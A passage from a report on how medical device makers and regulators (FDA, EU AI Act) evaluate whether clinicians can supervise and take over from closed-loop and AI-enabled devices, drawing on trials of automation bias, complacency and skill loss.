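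This defence of the small sample is sufficient when a fault in the interface causes the errors, a good share of users would encounter it within one session, and the failure rate is not needed. Examples include testing whether nurses can find the stop button and whether they can tell from the screen that the controller is in automatic mode.

The defence is insufficient when the maker relies on takeovers to make an otherwise unacceptable device safe. The maker must then show a specific catch rate, for instance that nurses catch at least 95% of the controller's errors, and 15 successes support only a claim of about 82%. The defence is also insufficient when the cause of a missed error lies outside the interface, as when a nurse has grown complacent after three trouble-free months, because the screen has no flaw for the test to find. The FDA asks makers to consider rare scenarios in which an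 error could cause serious harm, but concedes that these are difficult to identify.

A larger sample solves part of the problem. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer’s Perspective* weighs the cost of each extra participant against the maker's expected loss from undetected errors. After 20 people had tried a needle-free adrenaline injector, the method put the best sample size at 100. For some devices, then, testing far more than 15 people is in the maker's own financial interest. For the controller, though, testing 100 nurses in one-hour sessions would give a more precise failure rate for one-hour sessions, but the rate after three months could still be quite different.

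The FDA recommends testing in actual use when simulation is inadequate, and a maker can do this as part of a clinical study. But participants in these studies usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users, so they may perform better than nurses will in routine use.

### What the maker has to submit

The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) concerns how much of this work a maker should send to the agency. The FDA issued the guidance in May and began to apply it on 1 August. It has three categories:

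| Category | Typical case | What the maker submits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A change that leaves the interface, users, uses, settings, training and labelling as they were | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | No critical task is new or affected, or the maker can justify leaving out test data | The above, with a rationale, descriptions of the users and interface, and known use problems |
| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and the FDA needs to see test data | A full report with the risk analysis and the validation test |

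A maker finds its category by answering up to four questions. Question A is whether the device is a modified version of an existing one, B is whether the change affects anything listed in the first row, and C is whether the device has critical tasks or, if it is a modified device, whether any critical tasks are new or affected. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that a yes to C led straight to category 3 in the 2022 draft. The final version adds question D, which is whether the maker should submit test data given the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing risk controls.

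In the FDA's examples, a new single-use lancet for drawing a drop of blood falls into category 2 because, although it involves critical tasks, it is simple and resembles lancets that have been on sale for years. An implanted infusion pump also falls into category 2 if the maker only enlarges its reservoir. It goes into category 3 if the maker replaces the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, because that change affects critical tasks on a complex interface with a history of use errors.

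At a public meeting in July, the FDA's human factors team said that the three considerations in question D have no fixed order of importance. The team also declined to define a complex interface, partly because artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex. Lenz quotes the guidance as including devices that involve "programming, monitoring, and/or maintenance", which seems to cover a controller that a nurse has to watch. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists other reasons to test, including novel technology and types of device with known use errors, such as infusion pumps. A new blood-pressure controller would therefore probably fall into category 3. Its maker could hardly cite a history of safe use, because nurses' long experience is of adjusting infusions by hand, which is a different task.

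The category determines what the maker submits, not how much testing it should do. Lenz advises companies to have their results ready whatever the category, because reviewers are likely to ask for them.

Updates to an autonomous device are harder to categorise. In the FDA's example for category 1, the maker of software that detects lesions in the gut improves the detection algorithm and leaves the interface alone, so a short statement is enough. A controller's maker might argue that a new dosing algorithm also belongs in category 1, since the buttons stay the same. But the new algorithm may fail in ways the nurse has not learned to recognise, or fail so rarely that she stops looking for failures. The FDA's definition of the interface includes the device's logic of operation, which gives a reviewer grounds to disagree with the maker.

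Even when a change affects critical tasks, the maker may offer a rationale in place of new tests, but the rationale must include "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective" (quoted in Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). If one of those controls is a nurse who takes over, the maker will need evidence about how nurses respond to the new version.

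## What regulators ask when a user must supervise and override

In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA describes the evidence it wants about users who take over from the device. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. The agency expects these devices to make treatment more consistent, prevent some human errors and relieve staff in emergencies. But a nurse who no longer sets the dose has less reason to look at the patient.

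### Four hazards of automation

The FDA names four ways automation can leave a user less able to step in. The examples here apply them to the blood-pressure controller.

- Automation bias: the screen shows a pressure on target, and the nurse doesn't compare it with a cuff reading.
- Complacency: she used to look every five minutes and now looks every half hour.
- Loss of situational awareness: she doesn't know that the dose has doubled since noon.
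- Skill degradation: when she has to set the infusion rate by hand, she is slow to choose one.

Misplaced trust and loss of skill develop at different speeds. A nurse can trust a wrong number on her first day with the controller, but she won't lose the skill of adjusting an infusion for months. A single simulator session might reveal misplaced trust, but it can't reveal a loss of skill that takes months to develop.

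The guidance also describes a hazard that arises when the controller works correctly. If the patient starts to bleed internally, the device raises the dose to keep blood pressure on target, so no alarm sounds. Without the controller, the pressure would fall and set off the monitor's alarm, or the nurse would notice that she kept having to raise the dose. The FDA therefore recommends showing the user the current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. A maker that tests only how nurses respond to device faults would miss this hazard.

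### Handing control over and back

The FDA defines entrance criteria as the information a device needs before it starts an automatic mode, and exit criteria as the information it gives the user when an automatic mode is ending. For the controller, entrance criteria might include the target pressure, the drug concentration and confirmation that the sensor works. The definitions are slightly odd, since "criteria" normally means conditions. The agency also wants makers to define the conditions for switching between modes and to make them clear on the screen.

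The FDA gives the example of a drug-delivery device whose sensor comes off. The device alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. To take over safely, she needs to know why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient has received and how the patient's vital signs have changed. When she restarts the automatic mode, the device should prompt her to enter how much drug she gave by hand in the meantime. Otherwise it could exceed its limit on the total dose.

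Users also need a warning before the device reaches its limits. One sign is that the pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected and the patient's pressure is still too low. If a fault puts the device into a fallback mode that needs a response, the maker should consider how quickly the user can react, whether she can get at the controls and what training she needs. (The design of the fallback itself is a matter for "Limits built into the device".)

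All these measures help only when the device can detect that something is wrong. If a sensor reads too high but the value is still plausible, the device gives no message, and the nurse has to notice the error herself.

### When the user is a risk control

When a device's labelling, which includes the manual, instructs the user to recognise an emergent unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA's central demand is that the maker should supply human factors results showing that "reliance on user intervention constitutes an adequate risk control measure". "Emergent" here seems to mean that the condition arises during use, whether or not anybody listed it.

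If a maker relies on an instruction such as "watch the patient closely and stop the infusion if the reading seems wrong" to control a risk, it has to show that nurses notice when the reading seems wrong and act in time. Writing the instruction isn't enough, even if the maker can show that nurses have read and understood it.

Leaving the instruction out of the manual would do little to help a maker avoid this demand. The FDA separately asks makers to verify that users can perform the tasks a fallback mode requires, and to validate any risk control that depends on how users respond to faults or to automation-related errors. Without the instruction, the maker would also have to explain what else protects the patient.

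The agency does not define "adequate" and gives no catch rate, time limit or number of participants. A maker could call the control adequate after all 15 nurses in a test took over in time, but that result still allows a miss rate as high as 18%. If an unsafe state arises in 1 of 1,000 sessions, harm could then occur in as many as 1 in about 5,600 sessions. That rate may be acceptable for a brief drop in pressure but probably not for a stroke. Before the test, the maker should therefore work out the catch rate it needs from the severity of the harm and the device's own failure rate.

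### Simulated and actual use

The FDA accepts simulated validation tests for closed-loop devices, including tests that connect the real device to a virtual patient. But because automation-related use errors may be unpredictable, it suggests testing during actual use when simulation would not give realistic and meaningful results. It leaves the manufacturer to decide which scenarios need testing in actual use.

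Whoever writes a simulated scenario has to decide which error to look for, but nurses on a ward may develop habits that nobody thought of, such as treating a steady pressure as a sign that the patient is well, or using the controller to cover for a colleague's break.

Serious failures are rare in actual use. If the controller fails in 1 of 1,000 sessions, a study of 500 sessions has a 61% chance of containing no failures. The maker can't deliberately give a real patient the wrong dose to see whether the nurse notices. A study on the ward can show how often nurses look at the device and how they use it when it works, but it can't measure how many failures they catch unless it is very large, so the maker still needs a simulator for that.

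The FDA recommends that the device keep a log of mode changes, clinician interventions and everything the user enters, which makes takeovers on the ward easy to count. The log doesn't show when a clinician should have taken over but didn't, so finding those cases requires comparing it with the patient's record.

The agency also wants scenarios and post-test surveys designed to detect complacency and automation bias. The surveys seem weaker than the scenarios, because a complacent nurse believes she is watching closely enough and will probably say so.

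### Training that includes failures

The FDA says users should learn what can impair the device's performance, how to recognise that it is nearing its limits and how to switch out of automatic mode. It adds that it may be important for trainees to experience the hazards themselves. They could use a simulator to experience a failure of the automation, an alarm that does not sound, a rare emergency, or their own loss of awareness of what the device is doing. The FDA argues that this encourages critical thinking and teaches trainees to recover from errors, but it cites no experiments in support.

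If everyone in the maker's test has practised on a failing controller, the results apply only to hospitals where every nurse has done the same, including temporary nurses working a single night shift. A nurse who saw the controller fail in training yesterday will watch it more suspiciously than one who saw it fail last year, so the gap between training and test should be similar to the gap between training and use on the ward.

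### Learned functions and the human-AI team

The closed-loop guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but the FDA asks makers of learned controllers to describe the model, how they trained it and how well the data represent the intended patients. It does not discuss how a user should supervise these controllers.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers AI-enabled devices in general. Its usability appendix is for cases where the maker does not have to submit a human factors validation report, typically because the device has no critical task, so it does not replace the validation test for a blood-pressure controller. The appendix is useful mainly for devices that give people information, where the likely error is misreading or misapplying it, and it also covers harms that are not serious.

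The FDA says users often can't check a deep neural network's recommendation themselves, even with full details of the model. It expects this to be harder when users have little training in interpreting models, when they must act urgently, when no evident biological mechanism explains the output, and when updates keep changing the model. A maker that relies on information to control a risk should show that users can find and apply that information. For complex devices, the agency suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted each output and what they did next. It also warns in the draft that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, which is close to its position on closed-loop devices.

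The main part of the draft covers the performance of the "human-AI team". For some devices, the most important evidence is the software's accuracy on its own. For others, it is whether users perform at least as well with the new device as they do alone or with another device. In medical imaging, makers test users' performance with a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with and without the software.

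An average from such a study can hide poor supervision. Suppose doctors are right on 85% of images when working alone and 94% when using the software, which is itself wrong on 5% of the images. On that 5%, doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, but doctors who have seen the software's wrong answer are right only 30% of the time. The overall result improves even though the software makes doctors much more likely to miss its errors. A maker that presents the doctor as the safeguard should report results separately for the images the software got wrong, and include enough of them to give a reliable figure.

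The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. MedTech Dive had reported that it was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to be completed if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

The FDA is also prioritising finalising its guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices, which it issued in draft in September. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes the 50-page draft, which covers subjects including latency, control of the instruments' motion, clinical data, labelling and training. The agency discussed autonomy at a workshop on 2 and 3 December, announced in *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). RAPS, a society of regulatory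 professionals, reports in *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* that the agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems.

### The international standard and European law

For closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing such controllers, or an equivalent method. The standard has clauses on usability, alarms, data logging, fallback modes and the disturbances a controller must withstand. The FDA takes its definition of fallback mode from the standard and also refers to its idea of a mental model, a description of how the device works that lets the user understand when it is reaching its limits. The FDA cites no clause of the standard for the four automation hazards or for the demand to show that relying on the user is adequate.

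Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These systems include AI-based medical devices that a notified body has to assess. The overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The Act also requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

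Article 14 does not prescribe a test, so a maker could argue that a stop button, a clear display and a good manual give overseers everything the article lists. The word "effectively" gives an assessor grounds to ask whether overseers catch failures, but the FDA demands results more explicitly.

The two sets of rules also differ in which devices they cover best. The AI Act does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so a conventional blood-pressure controller probably falls outside Article 14, although the FDA's demand applies to it in full. A controller that learned its dosing from data would come under Article 14, but the closed-loop guidance is much less useful to its maker.

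As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Designing a takeover test

The closed-loop guidance contains no protocol for testing takeovers. The design below is built from the FDA's demands, but the agency has not endorsed it.

The maker first chooses the events that the nurse should catch. For the blood-pressure controller, four would cover quite different kinds of takeover:

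| Event | What the nurse can see | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sensor comes off | An alarm and a notice that the pump is running at a preset rate | Set the dose by hand and reattach the sensor |
| The patient stops responding to the drug | A warning that the pump is at its maximum rate | Call a doctor, because the treatment has to change |
| The sensor reads 20 millimetres of mercury too high | A pressure on target and no alarm | Check with a cuff, leave automatic mode and raise the dose |
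| The patient bleeds internally | A pressure on target and a slowly rising dose | Keep the controller running, call for help and look for the cause |

Stopping the controller is the wrong response to the last event because the patient needs the drug. A test that counted every press of the stop button as a success would score this mistake as correct.

Each event needs a deadline. Suppose a model of the patient predicts harm 15 minutes after the sensor starts to drift, and a corrected dose takes 3 minutes to restore the pressure. The nurse then has 12 minutes to notice the problem, understand it and act. The clock starts when the drift does because the maker also wants to measure the time before she looks at the screen.

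The session should begin with a long period in which nothing goes wrong. The FDA does not specify how long, but an hour is almost certainly too short for complacency to develop. A full simulated shift would be better. Better still, the maker could recruit nurses who have already used the controller for months in a clinical study. During the quiet period, the nurses need competing work, such as a second patient, records to complete and alarms from other machines, in the amounts observed on real wards.

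Participants should not know when a failure will occur, or that one will. This is hard to arrange because people expect something to happen in a simulator. One remedy is for each nurse to work several sessions, most of them uneventful, with the failure placed at random. The uneventful sessions also show how often nurses interfere with a controller that is working properly. This matters because a nurse who switches the controller off whenever she has doubts will catch all its failures, but her patients will lose its benefits.

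The main measures are whether the nurse detected the problem, how long she took to act, and whether she did the right thing. The maker should record them separately because they point to different remedies. Late detection suggests a poor display or too little monitoring. A quick but wrong response suggests poor training or a loss of skill. The virtual patient's condition at the end shows whether the takeover would have prevented harm.

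A comparison group of nurses would adjust the infusion by hand, with the same faulty sensor and the same competing work. If they miss the fault just as often, the cause is the sensor, not the automation. This applies the idea of comparing the human-AI team with the user alone, although the FDA does not ask for this comparison in takeover tests.

The number of participants will be the main obstacle. Supporting a catch rate of 95% takes 59 nurses per event, so testing all four events with new nurses for each would need 236 nurses. A maker could reasonably use groups of 59 only for the two events without an alarm, where the patient depends most on the nurse's vigilance, and test the other two with the usual 15 nurses each, for a total of 148.

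The maker can check part of the result against actual use. If nurses looked at the controller every 4 minutes in the simulator but look every 20 minutes on the ward, the catch rate measured in the simulator is probably higher than the rate on the ward.

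## Experiments on people supervising medical automation

Engineers worried about how well people supervise machines long before medical AI existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft where operators who once controlled a process by hand now watch a computer control it, and take over when something goes wrong. She argued that only someone still controlling the process could do this job well.

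Operators take over when the process is going wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but manual skill fades without practice. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects, and then can't tell whether the swings on the display come from the fault or from her own mistakes. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, whereas someone who has to act at once after hours of watching knows very little.

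Earlier vigilance experiments had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so she is badly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right.

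Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, but later researchers did, and they found that boredom was not the main cause of poor monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed these studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

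*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes some of the experiments. Participants with several tasks monitored the automation worst when it was highly and constantly reliable. When they had only one task, its reliability made no difference. In another experiment, people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Moving the automated task to the middle of the screen did not help, which suggests that people were attending to other work and not merely looking in the wrong place. That can be a sensible choice, since the other work needs doing and the automation usually doesn't need watching.

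A nurse who supervises a good blood-pressure controller while caring for a second patient meets both conditions for complacency, so her miss rate depends partly on how reliable the controller is. Suppose the maker cuts unsafe states from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 10,000, and nurses, who now almost never see one, miss half of them as a result instead of a tenth. The tenfold improvement in the device then only halves the rate of harm, from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000.

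### Doctors given wrong advice

Most medical experiments concern software that advises a doctor. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the experiment among other studies of doctors using AI. The results, by experience, were:

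| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong, although the evidence against the suggestion was on the screen. No group read the same images without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include that baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct advice made a correct decision much more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the level without AI.

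*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which errors in AI recommendations worsened physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output critically. The 44 participants, in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the reasoning at 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without them. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

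The errors affected only half the cases. If both groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. Because the comparison group received error-free advice, the trial measures how much worse physicians do with wrong advice than with right advice. It doesn't show whether they would have done better with no AI.

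Supervisors can also fail by rejecting correct output. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A person with the power to override such a model can make results worse, so experiments should count unnecessary overrides as well as missed errors.

All of these results come from artificial settings, and some evidence from real consultations points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared clinical notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Wholesale copying therefore seems unlikely. The trial is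 much weaker evidence on whether physicians catch the chatbot's errors, because a physician can accept a wrong suggestion and write it in her own words, and a few such cases would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

### Skill after months of use

Researchers can use colonoscopy to study whether people lose skills through months of disuse, because doctors sometimes use AI that marks suspicious growths on the video and sometimes work without it. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one growth of a kind that can become cancer. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviewed, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

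Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI once they are used to it. At four Polish centres, they compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before it was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Sánchez treats this as a reason to investigate rather than a demonstrated effect, because a before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI. The later patients may have been different, especially if doctors tended to use AI more on some kinds of patient than others, and a busier clinic could also lower detection. The confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small. Even if AI caused the fall, doctors may have lost skill or just got into the habit of searching less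 carefully, which they could correct within days.

A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it. If it confirmed a loss of about 6 points, a clinic that always has working AI could still get better results overall, given how much the AI adds. The loss would matter when the AI failed, which is the situation that matters for a blood-pressure controller, because a nurse adjusts the drug by hand only when the controller has stopped or gone wrong.

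### Taking over from devices that act

A doctor who reads a wrong suggestion still has to write down a diagnosis, which gives her a moment to doubt the suggestion. A closed-loop device carries on unless somebody intervenes, so the nurse supervising it has to decide to check it. Her typical error is to do nothing, while the typical error in the experiments with written cases is to adopt a wrong answer. Slides on a NASA website summarise research showing that a higher degree of automation generally brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

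Experiments in which clinicians must take over from a failing closed-loop device are hard to find. Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) came close in *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, a study of automated fluid treatment. They asked 20 anaesthesiology residents and faculty to manage a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. A week later the participants repeated the case, but a controller secretly gave the fluids and the simulator ignored whatever fluids they ordered. The controller started treatment significantly earlier than the clinicians had. The researchers compared the controller with clinicians, and the controller never failed, so the participants never had to take over from it. With the same simulator, the researchers could have made the controller stop responding or overdose the patient, and timed how long the participants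 took to notice.

Designers of these systems often assume that clinicians will be able to take over when needed. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that a controller alert the clinician when the patient does not respond as expected, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot. This is a reasonable design requirement, but it does not show that the clinician will respond well. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* observes that researchers have largely overlooked the need for anaesthetists to switch manually between modes.

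Surgical robotics has more experiments with people, but most of them don't test supervision. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robots that assist a surgeon by moving the camera or clearing blood, lists outcomes such as shorter operations, lower workload and greater confidence. A surgeon with less work and more confidence may also be more complacent, so these results don't show whether she would catch the robot's mistakes.

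*Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) reports two surgical experiments that varied how closely a person supervised a robot. Minimal supervision worked best for simple tasks such as a straight horizontal cut. On more complex tasks, closer supervision improved performance because the person made up for what the robot could not sense or compute. This supports the idea that human involvement can help, at least when the person stays engaged throughout. However, closer supervision also made these tasks take longer, and makers of autonomous devices usually hope to save that time.

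Robots can also ask for help when they are uncertain, so the supervisor does not have to watch constantly and guess what the robot will do next. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that earlier work on this approach relied mainly on simulated tasks and simulated supervisors. Simulated supervisors respond as programmed, so they can be used to test the robot's requests but not whether a tired surgeon would respond in time. The researchers used a real surgical robot and real human interventions, but they mainly studied how well the robot's uncertainty predicted failure.

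A realistic takeover experiment is quite feasible. In *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, anaesthetists took over the care of a simulated patient for 45 minutes during a leg amputation, with colleagues playing the surgeon and nurses. Most of the session was uneventful, but three incidents, including bleeding, occurred in the middle. The experiment compared ways of keeping records, but a researcher could use much the same session with a drug controller that fails.

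Until somebody runs such experiments, the maker of a controller can't assume that supervisors will miss errors at the rate found in the studies of advice. Researchers planted errors in half of the written cases in the Pakistani trial and in 12 of 40 mammogram suggestions, whereas a controller may fail once in a thousand sessions. Complacency research suggests that people will miss a larger share of failures when they are that rare. But a nurse can examine the patient, repeat a measurement or respond to an alarm, which a physician reading a written case could not do. Nurses might well do better than those physicians when a fault sets off an alarm, but they may do considerably worse when a pressure reading is wrong but plausible.

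### Which remedies have helped

People most readily propose explanations as the remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. The other two forms produced no significant gain.

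Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for those errors hardly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. Part of the gain may have come from the model itself, which was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every form, the step-by-step form no longer had a significant effect. (That restriction also removed the cases where the form could matter most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.)

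Radiologists did worse with the list of possible diagnoses. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis 80% of the time. The gap with the other formats is large but inexact, because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each group. The result is surprising because doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, and it means a maker can't assume a familiar format is safe.

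*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot for an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator. Explanations of individual predictions raised clinicians' accuracy. They also raised clinicians' trust, which is an improvement only when the prediction is reliable, and overreliance remained a concern.

Confidence displays have somewhat better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. Each assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light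 based on the average of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That gain is about half of the 14 points that physicians in the Pakistani trial lost because of planted errors, though the two trials used different models and are only roughly comparable. The interval is wide, so the gain could also be much smaller. The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show whether the general warning contributed anything. If the traffic light produced the gain, the remedy was largely a second automatic checker that showed people where to look. Such a checker is useful, but a mistake shared by all the models would get a green light, and physicians who have come to rely on the light would probably be less likely to catch it.

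Trials that impose a delay before a clinician may accept AI advice are hard to find. The nearest equivalent makes the clinician commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Physicians who answered first and then revised scored 82%, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

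Answering first therefore brought no visible benefit overall. But the researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so agreeing with it was usually a physician's best option. Committing to an answer first might still help in the rare cases where the AI is wrong. When physicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they used the AI and fell in 8%.

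Everett and colleagues also found a problem with having the physician answer first. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but in the answer-first group it had already received the physician's answer. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, against 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the physician's ideas is a poor check on them. A simple remedy is for the software to produce its answer before it receives the physician's and keep it hidden until she has committed to hers.

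Training has the weakest evidence, although the FDA recommends letting users of closed-loop devices experience failures in a simulator. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Comparable medical trials of failure training are hard to find, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Because unknown faults cannot be simulated, she noted, training for unspecified behaviour has to teach general strategies. She also warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

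### Whether oversight rules make devices safer

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, drew a political conclusion from this kind of evidence in a 2022 paper on government algorithms. Many rules allow an agency to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. Green objected that such rules rest on an unexamined assumption "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". If people can't, he argued, the rules make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt one it would otherwise have had to reject, and they let the agency avoid responsibility for the harm.

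Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote this argument and extend it to AI decision systems in general, including those in healthcare. They cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when the AI was not. Adding a human reviewer may therefore help less, or even do harm, as models improve.

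Oversight may still be useful despite this evidence. A person and an automated system together can perform worse than the better of the two alone, yet still improve on whichever one a hospital would otherwise have used. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a safeguard, since a nurse who occasionally intervenes unnecessarily but prevents one fatal overdose may be well worth having. Green's argument is strongest where an institution accepts a risky system because someone supervises it, but nobody has measured how well that person does so.

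Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that people can design oversight and test it. They concede that it fails easily, may sometimes be impossible, and can create an illusion of control when a person has the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. They call oversight effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A person can do this in three increasingly demanding ways: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting and overriding its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A manufacturer that claims one of these needs evidence for that one. For instance, a test in which nurses respond to an alarm supports a claim that they can take over, but is little evidence that they would detect an error that triggers no alarm.

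Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template for documenting oversight, but no trial results. They show how a maker could answer Green's argument, but not yet that the results would be favourable. They and Green disagree mostly about what to do until such results exist. Green's argument fits better with the FDA's demand for results from makers who rely on user intervention than with Article 14 of the AI Act, which prescribes no test.

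Gaube and colleagues also want more than one layer of oversight. Besides the nurse at the bedside, a hospital could have staff who review the controller's records over days or weeks. These reviewers might notice that it slightly overdoses patients with kidney disease, a pattern no nurse would see in one shift. The review would come too late for those patients, but it could lead the hospital or the maker to correct the controller before it treats others.

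## Virtual patients, bench rigs and animal studies

If supervisors will miss some of a controller's errors, its maker has to find as many as possible before the device treats anyone. Tests on animals and patients can't do this alone. In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA says that using them to evaluate a device in all clinically relevant scenarios "may not be feasible". If a blood-pressure controller's performance depends on five things, such as the patient's sensitivity to the drug and the speed of any bleeding, and each can take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations to test. A computer can try them all if somebody has written equations for how a patient responds. The FDA says such tests can supplement animal and clinical studies or provide an alternative to them.

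### Three ways to test a device on a model

The FDA describes three methods: mathematical analysis, entirely virtual testing and hardware-in-the-loop testing.

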